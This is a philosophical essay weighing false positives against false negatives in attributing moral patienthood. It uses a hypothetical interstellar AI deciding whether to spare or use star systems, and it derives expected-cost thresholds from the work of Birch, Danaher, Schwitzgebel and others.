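# Asymmetric costs of over- and under-attributing moral patienthood at cosmic scale

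## Moral patients, the two errors and an AI that must decide

A moral patient is a being that matters morally for its own sake. Humans are the standard example, and most people would add at least some animals. Anyone who deals with an unfamiliar kind of being can wrongly treat it as a mere thing or wrongly treat it as a moral patient. Philosophers have studied both errors mostly in cases involving animals, unresponsive hospital patients and, more recently, AI systems. The errors would be far larger in scale if an advanced AI spread from star to star, taking matter and energy as it went, and had to decide in each star system whether anything there mattered morally. It could destroy or exploit beings who matter, or it could give up vast resources to protect things that do not. The question is which error would be worse, and on what assumptions.

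### Who counts

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) uses the definition of a moral patient given above. The key phrase in that definition is "for its own sake". A museum protects a painting for the sake of its visitors, so the painting is not a moral patient. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* explains, there can be a reason to prevent an animal's suffering for the animal's own sake, regardless of the effects on anyone else.

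Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, including pain and pleasure but also fear, hope and mild discomfort. Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, illustrates the idea of a point of view with a child chasing a ball across a field. Physics can describe how both move, but only the child feels anything. A sentient being need not be highly intelligent, and it need not be able to reflect on its experiences or even know that it has them. Many philosophers hold that sentience is exactly what makes a being a moral patient. McClelland (2026) calls this view sentientism in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*.

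Some philosophers base moral status on something other than sentience. Long and colleagues think that robust agency, roughly the ability to set goals and pursue them on the basis of beliefs and desires, might be enough by itself. *Artificial Persons* (2026) lists recent authors who base moral status on preferences, agency or relationships. If any of them are right, an AI that tested only for sentience could overlook beings who matter.

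An AI can therefore get the facts wrong, for example by concluding that a creature that feels pain feels nothing, or it can get the facts right but be mistaken about which ones matter. Long and colleagues distinguish descriptive claims about the facts from normative claims about which facts matter, and a probability of moral patienthood has to cover both. Suppose an AI gives a 20 percent chance that certain organisms are robust agents, and a 50 percent chance that robust agency is enough for moral patienthood. If the two judgments are independent, the organisms have a 10 percent chance of being moral patients through robust agency alone.

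### The four outcomes

Imagine a probe reaches a star with six planets. One planet has thousands of branching mineral columns that grow, exchange electrical pulses and change their pattern when the probe shines a light on them. The columns might be a colony of living things, machines still running minds long after their builders died out, or elaborate crystals.

A star system like this one, in which the AI finds something that might be a moral patient, is a flagged system. The AI can spare the system by leaving all or part of it to its possible inhabitants, or use it by taking its matter and energy for other purposes. In work on space governance, *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (Haqq-Misra, 2023) already discusses sparing on this scale in the form of "interstellar parks", whole planets or planetary systems that visitors would leave as wilderness, with little or no exploration on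 site.

To keep the table small, suppose that the AI has only two options for the planet with the columns.

| | The columns are moral patients | The columns are only minerals |
|---|---|---|
| The AI treats them as moral patients and spares the planet | True positive: the inhabitants keep their world, and the AI gives up its resources for their sake | False positive: the AI gives up the resources and protects nobody |
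| The AI treats them as mere matter and uses the planet | False negative: the AI destroys or exploits beings who matter | True negative: the AI gains the resources and wrongs nobody |

McClelland describes the same four possibilities for someone who must decide how to treat an AI that may or may not be sentient. The AI in the example picks a row of the table. The facts determine which column it is in, and the AI may never find out which one.

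A false positive, or over-attribution, is treating something as a moral patient when it is not one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives some deliberately fanciful examples: a rescuer saves two teddy bears from a fire instead of one child, and a world leaves smallpox uncured in case the pipettes are moral patients. These errors are serious because they deprive others, here the child and the smallpox victims, of help they need, even though the rescuer and the teddy bears come to no harm.

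A false negative, or under-attribution, is treating a moral patient as if it were not one. Birch describes Kate Bainbridge, who at 26 developed inflammation of the brain and spinal cord and did not respond to anyone for about five months. Her clinicians presumed she was unconscious and did not explain the feeding tube or the other procedures to her. When she could communicate again, she described terror, and pain that she had tried to escape by holding her breath.

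Both terms describe a mismatch between the treatment and the facts, which can result even from a good decision. If the AI gives the columns a 10 percent chance of being moral patients and spares them, it has most likely committed a false positive. It may still have chosen well, as a fire crew does when it answers an alarm that turns out to be false.

The two errors lead to different losses: the forgone value, R, which is lost when the AI spares something it could have used, and the harm, H, which is done when it uses a system that contains moral patients. The AI gives up R whenever it spares a system, in both true and false positives, but sparing protects someone only in a true positive.

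Long and colleagues think it is reasonable to play safe when one error is clearly much worse than the other, as they think is often the case with animals. They do not think this carries over easily to AI systems, where both errors could do grave harm. Carlsmith similarly argues that some trade-offs have no safe side, so the probability of moral patienthood matters. An AI choosing between beings that may be moral patients and the resources of a planet looks much more like this kind of case, at least until someone has estimated R and H.

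### Probability, verdict and treatment

Disagreements about moral status often run together the probability that a being matters, the verdict on it, and the treatment that follows.

The probability is a degree of belief, and for alien life it would be a shaky one. In *Do Aliens Have Inalienable Rights?* (Nautilus, 2017), the philosopher Peter Singer points out that humans recognize suffering in other species by analogy, from similar nervous systems and behavior, and that common ancestry strengthens the inference. This method is hard to apply even to an octopus, whose last common ancestor with humans was a worm-like creature some 600 million years ago. The mineral columns have no nervous system and presumably share no ancestor with anything on Earth, so the AI would have only their behavior to compare. If it estimates 10 percent, then 2 percent or 40 percent might be nearly as defensible.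 McClelland raises this problem for any rule that relies on a cutoff, because when the margin of error straddles the cutoff, nobody can say with confidence which side the case falls on.

The AI must reach a yes-or-no verdict on whether to count the columns as possible moral patients when it acts. A "yes" does not require a probability above one half. Birch's verdict, "sentience candidate", uses no number. It applies when the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify risks to the being's welfare and design precautions. The columns could well fail the second test, since an AI might suspect that they have minds without knowing what would hurt them. Birch has a separate category, "investigation priority", for things that fall short of candidacy but might reach it after more study, and the columns would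 probably belong there.

After reaching a verdict, the AI must decide how to treat the columns. In Birch's framework, a positive verdict obliges decision-makers to ask which precautions are proportionate to the risk, but it doesn't determine the answer. The AI might spare the one planet and use the other five. It might have to spare the star as well, if the columns live on its light. Even certainty that the columns were moral patients would not settle how to treat them. Long and colleagues note that how much a being matters, what is good or bad for it, and what others owe it are further questions.

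We also can't infer a being's moral status from how it is treated. Kant thought that people should avoid cruelty to animals because it might lead them to mistreat humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this to show that good reasons to treat a being as if it had a certain status may have nothing to do with the being's own sake. Similarly, an AI that left the columns standing because they were scientifically interesting would not be over-attributing moral status to them.

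The verdict may not be necessary. Singer suggests giving a possibly suffering being equal consideration "with a discount for uncertainty", which bases the weight of its interests directly on the probability. A verdict is easier to apply and easier for others to check, but it discards information, since a 10 percent chance and a 90 percent chance can both lead to a "yes". That is a serious loss when a planet is at stake on one side and perhaps a whole people on the other. It seems better to keep the probability and compare it with a threshold, p*, the probability of moral patients above which sparing the planet is better than using it. The verdict then follows from the comparison of costs and doesn't have to be settled beforehand.

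### One policy for many systems

An attribution policy is the rule by which the AI decides which beings to treat as moral patients, and how. On Earth, a person or a committee could rule on each doubtful case, but a probe in another star system would have to wait years for a ruling. The nearest system is a little over four light-years from the Sun, so a probe there would wait almost nine years for its makers to answer a question. At a thousand light-years, the wait would be two thousand years. Haqq-Misra, writing about missions that humans send and govern, concludes that communication delays may make some autonomy in decisions unavoidable.

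The makers cannot settle the cases before launch either. Centauri Dreams' *the ethics of unintended consequences* (2013) notes that intelligent beings without industry might be undetectable until a probe arrives. The AI will probably be the first to see whatever is on the planet with the columns, and its makers can only have given it general instructions.

An AI could stop at every flagged system and wait for an answer from home. Stars last for billions of years, so waiting is feasible, but the authority at home would have to survive for millennia and keep up with what might be a large number of questions. According to Centauri Dreams (2012), self-reproducing probes could in theory spread across the disk of a galaxy in about a million years, at speeds well below that of light. The Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars. If only one system in a million contained something ambiguous,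 the AI would face a hundred thousand decisions like the one about the columns.

The obvious way to equip so many probes is to copy one, which also copies its policy. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) deliberately proposes something similar. Every departing probe would carry a superintelligent AI that enforced one universal code in the system where it settled, because punishment from across millions of light-years would come far too late. The code covers property, the destruction of the universe and the creation of astronomical suffering, but not who counts as a moral patient. Forethought acknowledges that if all the copies share a bug, every settled system has it. A shared attribution policy would likewise risk a correlated error, with the same mistake repeated in every system that uses it. The makers could send corrections, as the nightwatchman proposal also envisages,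 but a correction travels no faster than light, and it cannot restore a planet that the AI took apart a thousand years earlier.

### What is at stake, and the order of the comparison

Either error can become enormous when repeated. Astronomical waste is the value lost when cosmic resources that could support good lives go unused. Bostrom introduced the idea in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) to measure the value lost by settling the universe late. An AI that needlessly spared system after system would cause the same kind of loss.

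A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering in cosmically significant amounts. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) names space colonization by AI as a possible source, because an AI with no concern for suffering would accept any amount of it for a slight gain. An AI that mistook suffering minds for mere machinery could do much the same.

Comparing the two errors takes seven steps, in this order:

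1. Test the general argument that denying moral status is the worse error. If it held everywhere, the AI could always spare and the remaining steps would be unnecessary.
2. Set out the treatments open to the AI, and derive the threshold p* from R and H.
3. Estimate R, the cost of a false positive.
4. Estimate H for cases in which using a system destroys or displaces the beings who live there.
5. Estimate H for cases in which the AI keeps such beings and exploits them, including the chance of suffering on a vast scale.
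6. Adjust the result for one policy applied in every flagged system, where errors are correlated.
7. Test the policy against different moral views, among them the total view, on which an outcome is better the greater its sum of welfare, whoever has it.

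## Testing the argument that denying moral status is the worse error

Many philosophers who have compared the two errors think that wrongly denying a being moral status is worse than wrongly granting it, and that we should therefore treat a being as a moral patient when in doubt. They have usually had animals, fetuses or robots in mind. If their argument held for every being whose status is uncertain, an AI could spare every system flagged as a possible moral patient without estimating what it was giving up.

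### The risk-asymmetry argument

Danaher (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and Our Relationships with Unknown Minds*, sets out the reasoning step by step. The name "risk-asymmetry argument" refers to the large difference between what the two mistakes would cost. Applied to someone deciding whether to eat meat, the argument runs like this:

1. The person must either eat meat or give it up, and doesn't know which is morally acceptable.
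2. The answer depends on whether animals have moral status, which the person does not know and perhaps cannot know.
3. If animals have moral status, eating meat is clearly wrong, because it has a high moral cost and little moral benefit. Giving it up is acceptable.
4. If animals have no moral status, both choices are acceptable, and eating meat has at most a minimal advantage.
5. People ought to minimize expected moral costs, at least where those costs are obvious.
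6. So the person ought to give up meat, despite the uncertainty.

None of these steps gives a probability that animals matter. The argument works without one only because the benefit of eating meat is assumed to be minimal. If a person would lose almost nothing by giving up meat, almost any chance that animals matter is enough reason to do so, but a person who would lose a lot needs to know how large that chance is.

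The argument works well for factory-farmed chickens. In *Dangers on both sides*, the philosopher Robert Long points out that treating chickens well has few downsides even if they turn out not to be moral patients, and that the benefits of factory farming are negligible compared with the suffering it may cause.

*Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) quotes and examines a broader claim by Birch. He argues that people who deny the sentience of sentient beings tend to do them terrible harm. Treating non-sentient beings as sentient may also do some harm, because precautions can be expensive and slow and can distract from other cases. But Birch thinks this harm is often much less serious and "of a different, more controllable kind".

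Some historical evidence supports the first half of this claim. Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, writes that decision-makers have repeatedly overlooked serious risks because they were too sure that a being felt nothing. Danaher mentions a common analogy with the many cultures that denied at least some elements of moral status to slaves and women. But this record consists only of cases in which people denied moral status to beings who had it, so it can't show how much harm false positives would do on a similar scale.

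If a future civilization ran trillions of AI minds, even a small chance of overlooking their sentience would mean an enormous amount of expected suffering, but the value lost by protecting them may grow just as fast. Suppose that wrongly using one star system does 50 units of harm, and needlessly sparing one loses 10 units of value. For a million systems, the figures are 50 million and 10 million, and the ratio is still five to one. A larger scale strengthens the case for protection only if the loss from the precaution doesn't grow with it, as with a research project or a change to one design that all the AI minds share. The loss from sparing stars does grow, because each spared star adds to it.

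### Danaher's reversal

Danaher accepts the method but thinks that, for robots and other artificial beings, it may support the opposite conclusion. Giving a machine more moral respect than it deserves takes time, attention and resources that could have gone to more deserving beings. A common reply is that compassion grows with use, as a parent's love does when a second child arrives. Danaher, who has two children, finds this appealing but notes that parents don't gain any more hours in the day, so the first child gets less of their time.

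The evidence for a limit on compassion itself comes mainly from *Tree-Huggers Versus Human-Lovers* (Rottman, Crimston and Syropoulos, 2021), which reports three studies with 985 participants in all. Danaher describes the participants as US residents recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They placed family, friends, people of other ethnicities, parrots, rainforests and other entities at different distances from the center of a circle of moral concern. Most people put family and friends closest. Over a third valued animals and nature more than people from marginalized or stigmatized groups. Rottman and colleagues called these participants "tree-huggers" and those with the opposite priorities "human-lovers". They found that both groups expressed the same total amount of moral concern.

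The tree-huggers also attributed more mental capacities to animals and fewer to people from those groups. This suggests that the same person may make both errors at once, attributing too much mind to some beings and too little to others.

Danaher concludes that false positives could be quite costly and that the supposed gain in empathy may not exist, but warns against reading too much into one study. The sample was not representative, other cultures might rank things differently, and the findings needed replication. Equal totals across the two groups the researchers compared also do not show that each person has a fixed budget of concern. The researchers did not follow anyone who came to care more about rainforests to see whether that person then cared less about strangers. An earlier study of children, *The developmental origins of moral concern*, has a similar limit. Total moral concern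 did not rise with age, which is consistent with a quota on compassion but does not establish one.

A much larger follow-up, *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025), weakens the case further. The team, which included all three of the tree-hugger researchers, analyzed existing surveys of 7,443 students and of 640,178 people in nationally representative samples. At least 25 percent valued nature over humans, and about 35 percent valued humans over nature. People who put nature first were somewhat more biased against outgroups, but the team found no consistent evidence that valuing nature comes at the expense of valuing humans. This result makes it hard to rely much on the idea that human compassion is zero-sum.

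Danaher also has a non-psychological reason for the reversal, which is that people could avoid the worst false negatives by not creating artificial beings whose status is in doubt. Joanna Bryson, a critic of robot rights, takes this position and would keep machines as tools. Danaher is unsure that people can resist building such beings, but thinks that creating fewer of them would still reduce the harm of wrongly excluding them.

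The reversal also assumes that the beings would receive a high moral status, including a right to exist. Danaher says it is much less persuasive if the status is low, using mice as an example. Treating mice with a little more care would require almost no sacrifice even if they didn't deserve it, but giving up all pest control for their sake could require a great one.

False positives about AI could do serious harm even if compassion were unlimited. In *Dangers on both sides*, Long notes that researchers try to make AI systems safe by deleting ones that behave dangerously, retraining them and exploiting their weaknesses. Some of this might be grossly immoral if the systems were moral patients, but people who wrongly believed they were might hinder safety work that protects everyone else. Long therefore sees no obvious "cautious" option. In *Everything and nothing is conscious* (2026), Jeff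 Sebo goes further and warns that people who believed AI systems were conscious might feel pressure to give them political rights, which could lead to human disempowerment or even extinction for the sake of entities with no inner life. Sebo still thinks that treating a subject as an object is often far worse than the reverse, but expects this to hold more reliably for animals than for AI.

### Cautious about which error?

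Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that advice to err on the side of caution is incomplete until someone specifies which error to avoid. A scientist who most fears publishing a falsehood will wait for strong evidence, while one who most fears missing a toxin will publish on weak evidence. Two cautious governments could likewise respond differently to some evidence that fish feel pain when caught. One that is mainly worried about the fish will restrict fishing, while one that is mainly worried about the people who catch and eat fish, and about their liberty, will allow it until the evidence is stronger.

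They also question Birch's use of the word "often". False positives could often be less harmful than false negatives and, in other cases, often be more harmful. Birch presumably means that false negatives tend to be worse. Showing this would require knowing how frequent and how severe each error is, which depends on unsettled questions about which beings are sentient and how much they can suffer.

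A mistake about whether insects are sentient could do great harm in either direction. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong put the number of insects at about 10^19. Suppose that an insect has one-millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain, and that we owe beings concern in proportion to that capacity. Insects would then count for as much as ten trillion people, compared with the roughly eight billion who exist, and ignoring them would be a moral disaster. But if insects feel nothing, a society that put them first would sacrifice human interests for no one's benefit. Even assuming that all insects are sentient wouldn't settle every case. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine a runaway trolley that will either destroy a colony of ten million ants or kill a neighbor, and ask which choice is the cautious one.

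Birch's hospital case is much easier and needs no special principle of caution. Even a small chance that Kate Bainbridge was conscious, multiplied by how much she would suffer if she was, outweighed the downsides of sedating her. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong treat this as ordinary expected-value reasoning, like giving up 1 unit to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000. A principle of caution makes a difference only when it recommends giving up more than the expected loss, such as 10 units to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing 500, where the expected loss is 5. The examples that make the asymmetry look obvious are therefore weak evidence for a general rule in favor of attributing moral status, because comparing expected losses gives the same answer in those cases.

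In Birch's defense, he would have citizens' panels judge which precautions are proportionate. On this reading, the asymmetry between the two errors is a reason to look for precautions, but people still have to decide how much to give up for them.

The bioethicist Tomasz Żuradzki raised a similar problem earlier, in *Against the Precautionary Approach to Moral Status* (2021), about laboratory stand-ins for the human brain, such as tissue grown from stem cells. On his account, a regulator who permits research on a stand-in with high moral status harms it significantly. A regulator who bans research on one without that status harms no stand-in but loses the expected social benefits, which could include medical advances. People who advise caution think the first mistake is much more important to avoid, possibly because they count only the welfare of the stand-ins and leave out the long-term benefits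 to humans. Żuradzki calls this priority "not a self-explanatory view" and asks its defenders to explain why even a very slight chance of under-attribution should stop the research.

In *The varieties of precaution* (2026), a commentary on Birch's book, Żuradzki asks for a more domain-sensitive justification of the priority, which seems fair. Someone who defends it for chickens can point to how little people would lose by treating them well, but defending it for beings around a distant star takes a separate argument, because the harm to them and the value of what the AI gives up could both be far larger or smaller.

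### Testing for states that would feel good or bad

McClelland proposes a way to make some progress without first working out which beings are conscious. Sentience requires both consciousness and states with valence, meaning states that are good or bad for the being that has them. Nobody knows how to test for consciousness in an unfamiliar being, but it may be easier to find out whether the being has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious.

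McClelland compares this with asking whether sharks experience color. Sharks lack the cone cells needed to tell colors apart, so biologists can rule out color experience without deciding whether sharks are conscious. Likewise, a being that has no states with valence is not sentient, whether it has no experiences or, like the beings that the philosopher David Chalmers calls "Vulcans", has only neutral ones.

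A little arithmetic shows what the test can and cannot do:

P(sentient) = P(has valenced states) × P(conscious, given that it has them)

Suppose an AI studies the mineral columns and concludes that they have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having valenced states. Their chance of being sentient is then at most 1 in 1,000, even if the AI has no idea how likely they are to be conscious. If the AI instead becomes almost certain that they have such states, their chance of being sentient is about equal to their chance of being conscious, which could still be almost anything. The test can therefore set an upper limit on the probability of sentience but not a lower one.

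Used in this way, the test could reduce both errors. An AI could avoid false positives by using systems where nothing can be good or bad for anyone. It could also avoid some false negatives, because a being that looks nothing like a conscious animal might have states worth worrying about. But an AI that treated every positive result as proof of sentience would make many new false-positive errors, since many simple machines might pass. McClelland recognizes this problem and concludes that the revised approach is "not really an improvement" as a guide to which beings deserve precautions.

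The test has difficulties even when it excludes beings. An observer might miss valence in an unfamiliar form, or see it in behavior that merely resembles human distress. Bodily changes play a large part in animal joy and anger, so it is unclear what to look for in a being with a very different body or none. A test for negative states might also cause the suffering it was meant to detect. An AI could check whether the columns act to end some states and prolong others. Finding nothing after a short search would be weak evidence, because the AI would not know how a column might show a preference. The test would also miss any being that matters because of its agency rather than its feelings.

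McClelland sees more promise in using the test to decide which AI systems to create. If developers avoid building AI with valenced states, they do not have to work out how to treat it. They may forgo some benefits if advanced AI turns out to need such states, but McClelland thinks it is up to critics to show that it does.

### Applying the argument to alien beings

A probe at the planet with the mineral columns faces the same kind of uncertainty about moral status as a person deciding whether to eat meat, so the argument's starting point also applies around other stars.

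The next premise is that, if the beings matter, using them does great moral harm and little moral good. The harm would also be great in the AI's case, at least if it would destroy a whole population, but the good may not be small. A person who eats meat gains a meal, while an AI that takes apart a planet gains material that might support other good lives, possibly far more than the planet has now. Danaher dismisses the resources that humans would keep by wrongly denying status to machines as a self-interested benefit. That reply doesn't apply to an AI that used the planet to support a large population, because it would be acting for the sake of others.

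The weakest premise is that using the columns has only a minimal advantage if they do not matter. McClelland explains that the precautionary principle requires only measures that sacrifice relatively little, but protecting the columns might require the AI to give up their whole star. One reply is that a star is a small loss for an AI with a hundred billion of them. If only one system in a million were flagged, the AI could spare them all and lose a millionth of its stars. That reply is good if what an agent must give up depends on how much it has, but less convincing if we count lives, because having other stars does not reduce the number of people this one could have supported.

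The instruction to minimize expected moral costs is hard to apply until someone decides whether unused resources count as one. If only harm to existing beings counts, and sparing the columns harms nobody, then even a tiny chance that they matter favors sparing them. If the absence of good lives that could have existed is also a loss, the AI has to weigh that loss against the possible harm to the columns, and the answer depends on the size of each and the probability that the columns matter. So the argument cannot show that an AI should always spare flagged systems without relying on a disputed view about the value of possible lives.

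Danaher's reversal does not give the AI a simple rule either. Its remedy is to avoid creating beings of doubtful status, but the columns already exist. Danaher himself contrasts artificial beings with animals and marginalized humans, who exist or would exist whatever we choose. The remedy still works for any minds the AI might build from the matter it takes. The research on moral concern is about humans, and an AI need not have a limited supply of compassion even if humans do. Its matter and energy would still be limited, so a star left to the columns could not also power a city.

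Birch's remark that false positives are more controllable holds up better. If the AI spares the planet and later learns that the columns are only minerals, it can still use what is left, but if it uses the planet and later learns that they were moral patients, it cannot bring them back. This is a reason to spare the planet while the AI is still learning, even when the probability that the columns are moral patients is too low to justify sparing it forever. The starlight that escapes in the meantime is lost for good, however, and the AI can correct a false positive only if it keeps investigating. If its policy forbade any close study of possible moral patients, it might leave a planet of crystals alone until the star burned out.

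## Choosing the possible treatments and deriving a threshold

How much an AI gives up by sparing a flagged system depends on what else it could do there. If its policy allows only taking everything or leaving everything, sparing the system may seem to require giving up far more than necessary. The AI's makers therefore need to list the possible treatments before they can work out how likely moral patients must be for a more protective treatment to be worth what the AI gives up.

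### Five ways to treat a flagged system

The mineral columns stand on one of six planets around their star. The AI could:

1. use everything, taking apart all six planets and capturing the star's light;
2. spare the planet with the columns and the light that falls on it, and use the rest;
3. spare the whole system;
4. postpone the decision, leaving the planet alone while it studies the columns;
5. relocate the columns, or rebuild their surroundings elsewhere, and then use the planet.

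Sparing one planet can mean giving up far fewer resources than sparing a whole system. A planet like Earth catches less than a billionth of its star's light, so the AI could collect nearly all the rest, provided it left a gap for the planet and kept the planet's orbit and temperature steady. Relocating the columns also seems to take few resources, because they weigh almost nothing compared with the planet, but it requires much more knowledge. An AI that can't tell whether a column is alive probably can't tell whether it would survive being moved. If the AI postpones, it must eventually choose one of the other four treatments, though the delay may help it choose better.

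### The threshold for two treatments

Suppose for now that the AI can only spare the planet or use it. The table gives the loss in each case relative to the AI's best case, which is using a planet where nobody lives. R is the forgone value, H is the harm, and p is the probability that the columns are moral patients.

| | Moral patients (probability p) | Only minerals (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
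| Spare the planet | R | R |
| Use the planet | H | 0 |

If the columns might have anything from an insect's feelings to a person's, H is the average harm across those possibilities, weighted by how likely each one is. The expected costs are then:

Sparing: p × R + (1 − p) × R = R

Using: p × H + (1 − p) × 0 = pH

Sparing is better when pH is greater than R, which means when p is greater than R/H. So the threshold is:

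p* = R/H

If R is 1 and H is 1,000, then p* is 0.001. If the chance of moral patients is 10 percent, using the planet has an expected loss of 100, so the AI should accept a loss of 1 to avoid it. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected loss is 0.1, so the AI should use the planet.

Computer scientists use the same reasoning when a program has to sort cases into two classes and one mistake costs more than the other, as when it screens patients for cancer. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, give the general formula:

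p* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Here C_FP is the extra cost of a false positive compared with a true negative, and C_FN is the extra cost of a false negative compared with a true positive. For the planet, C_FP is R − 0 = R. C_FN is H − R, because an AI that correctly spares the columns still gives up R. The denominator is R + (H − R) = H, so the formula again gives R/H.

If R is greater than H, the threshold is above 1 and no probability justifies sparing the planet. On these figures, even an AI that was certain about the columns would do less damage by using the planet than by sparing it. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) describes the general case, where one choice is no worse than the other whatever the facts are, so better information can't change the decision. This result is uncomfortable when the information is about whether somebody lives on the planet, and people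 who think the inhabitants have rights will reject adding up gains and harms in this way.

p and H enter the comparison only as a product, so a tenfold mistake about the harm distorts it as much as a tenfold mistake about the probability. Spending years refining the estimate of whether the columns feel anything would help little if the AI had only guessed how much using the planet would hurt them. R and H will also differ between star systems, so it makes more sense for the makers to give the AI the formula and a way to estimate R and H than to give it a single threshold for every star.

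### Counting a gain twice

The table is easy to get wrong. Elkan's example is a widely used set of German credit data, which came with a table of costs for a bank deciding on loans. Refusing a customer who would have repaid costs 1, lending to one who defaults costs 5, and both correct decisions cost 0. The two entries for refusal, 1 and 0, should be equal, because a bank that refuses a loan ends up with the same money whoever the applicant was.

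Elkan checks the table against the bank's actual gains and losses. With one customer of each of the four types, the bank gains 1 and loses 5, for a net loss of 4. With four customers who borrow and repay, it gains 4. The difference is 8, but using the table gives 6.

The same mistake with the columns would be to enter zero for correctly sparing them, on the grounds that the AI did the right thing. The threshold then becomes R/(R + H). When R is 1 and H is 1,000, this makes almost no difference. But when R is 900, the faulty threshold is 0.47 and the correct one is 0.9. When R is 2,000, the faulty threshold is 0.67, although on these figures the AI should never spare the planet.

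The makers could also count R twice, as a cost of sparing and as a benefit of using. Sparing then costs R, using costs pH − R, and the threshold doubles to 2R/H. A less obvious version of this error is to count a star's energy as one gain and the lives that energy would support as another. The makers can catch these errors by asking how much better off the AI would be if it used an empty planet instead of sparing it. The answer should be R. If the table gives 2R, some gain has been counted twice. Elkan recommends working with benefits, all measured from the situation before the decision, to make such mistakes easier to avoid.

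### Adding a middle treatment

Now let H be 1,000 and let the AI choose among three treatments. Using the whole system loses nothing if nobody is there. Sparing the planet and its light gives up 1 unit of value and prevents 90 percent of the harm. Sparing the whole system gives up 100 units and prevents all of the harm. The expected losses are 1,000p for using the whole system, 1 + 100p for sparing the planet and its light, and 100 for sparing the whole system.

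| Chance of moral patients | Use everything | Spare the planet and its light | Spare the whole system | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 100 | Use everything |
| 0.01 | 10 | 2 | 100 | Spare the planet |
| 0.1 | 100 | 11 | 100 | Spare the planet |
| 0.5 | 500 | 51 | 100 | Spare the planet |
| 0.995 | 995 | 100.5 | 100 | Spare the system |

There are now two thresholds. The middle treatment becomes better than using everything when 1,000p exceeds 1 + 100p, which happens at a probability of about 0.0011. Full sparing becomes better than the middle treatment when 1 + 100p exceeds 100, at a probability of 0.99. Without the middle treatment, the AI would have a single threshold of 0.1. At a probability of 0.05, it would destroy the columns, even though it could have protected most of what mattered at a loss of 1. At 0.5, it would give up the whole system, even though giving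 up one planet would have protected the columns nearly as well.

The result depends on the assumption that the middle treatment prevents 90 percent of the harm. If the columns are an early stage of something that would one day have spread to the other five planets, leaving them only one might prevent just half the harm. The middle treatment would then have an expected cost of 1 + 500p, and full sparing would become the better choice at a probability of about 0.2 instead of 0.99. An AI that knows little about the columns can't be confident about how much harm the middle treatment would prevent, which is a good reason to find out more before it takes the other planets.

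### When postponing is worth it

Doctors who suspect tuberculosis can similarly treat the patient now, test first or do neither. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, explain that without a test, the same formula gives a single threshold for treatment. With an imperfect test there are two thresholds, and testing is useful only when the probability of tuberculosis lies between them. Below the lower threshold, even a positive result would not justify treatment, and above the upper one, even a negative result would not justify withholding it.

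Leave out the middle treatment, and suppose that fully sparing the columns loses 100 units of value, while using them loses 1,000 if they are moral patients. Suppose also that a harmless study would correctly identify 90 percent of moral patients and 90 percent of mere minerals. Ignoring any loss from delay, the AI should study the columns first if the probability that they are moral patients is between about 0.012 and 0.5. At 10 percent, using and sparing each have an expected loss of 100, while acting on the study's result has an expected loss of 28. Studying first is therefore better if the delay loses less than 72 units.

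Real figures would be much less certain. Doctors can measure a tuberculosis test's accuracy by later confirming who has the disease, but the AI would have no confirmed alien minds against which to check its test. De Rooij and colleagues also note that a costly or harmful test can be the wrong choice even when the probability lies between the two thresholds.

Their review also suggests that the makers should not set thresholds by intuition. For patients with lung tuberculosis whose sputum shows no bacteria under the microscope, calculated treatment thresholds are around 2 to 3 percent, but most physicians say they wouldn't treat below 20 to 50 percent. In a study of 28 health professionals in Rwanda, the intuitive threshold was 52.5 percent, while the calculated ones ranged from 2.7 to 11.9 percent. This may be because clinicians seem to regard a death from an unjustified treatment as worse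 than a death from a disease they left untreated.

This bias might have the opposite effect for the AI, because a doctor acts by treating the patient, whereas the AI acts by taking the planet apart. If it leaves the planet alone, the lives that the planet's matter could have supported are lost by omission. Makers who shared the physicians' instinct might therefore set the threshold too low. Or they might be right to treat doing harm as worse than failing to do good, in which case H should include the extra weight explicitly so that others can question it.

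### Schwitzgebel's dilemma and five options

In *The Full Rights Dilemma for AI Systems of Debatable Moral Personhood*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2023) examines the choice between all-or-nothing and graded treatment for AI systems that might deserve as much moral consideration as humans, or far less. Denying these systems rights risks doing them terrible wrongs, while granting them full rights risks sacrificing real human interests for machines that have no interests worth the sacrifice.

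Schwitzgebel imagines a system that has a 15 percent chance of being a person and costs $10 a month to run. Its owner would rather spend the money on a Disney subscription. Deleting the system is then a bit like rolling a die to get the subscription, knowing that somebody nearby will be killed if it lands on 1. But giving such systems full rights can also harm people. If six of them are in one burning room and five humans are in another, a rescuer who treats them all as equals must leave the humans and save six machines that are probably not conscious.

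Schwitzgebel's *Debatable AI Persons* compares five responses: no rights, full rights, animal-like rights, credence-weighted rights and patchy rights. Under no rights, the AI could use everything in the system. Under full rights, it would probably have to spare everything, since we would not let a newcomer take five of the six planets around somebody else's star. Both responses can be applied to a star system, but they are the extremes, and the middle treatment improved on them.

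Animal-like rights would resemble the protection of laboratory vertebrates, which researchers may kill only with a justification. Schwitzgebel points out that this would burden humans little, because people would sacrifice the AI systems whenever the burden became more than minimal. Such rights would rule out destroying the columns pointlessly. But an AI seeking a planet's worth of metal would always have a justification, so the columns would be safe only on planets it had no use for.

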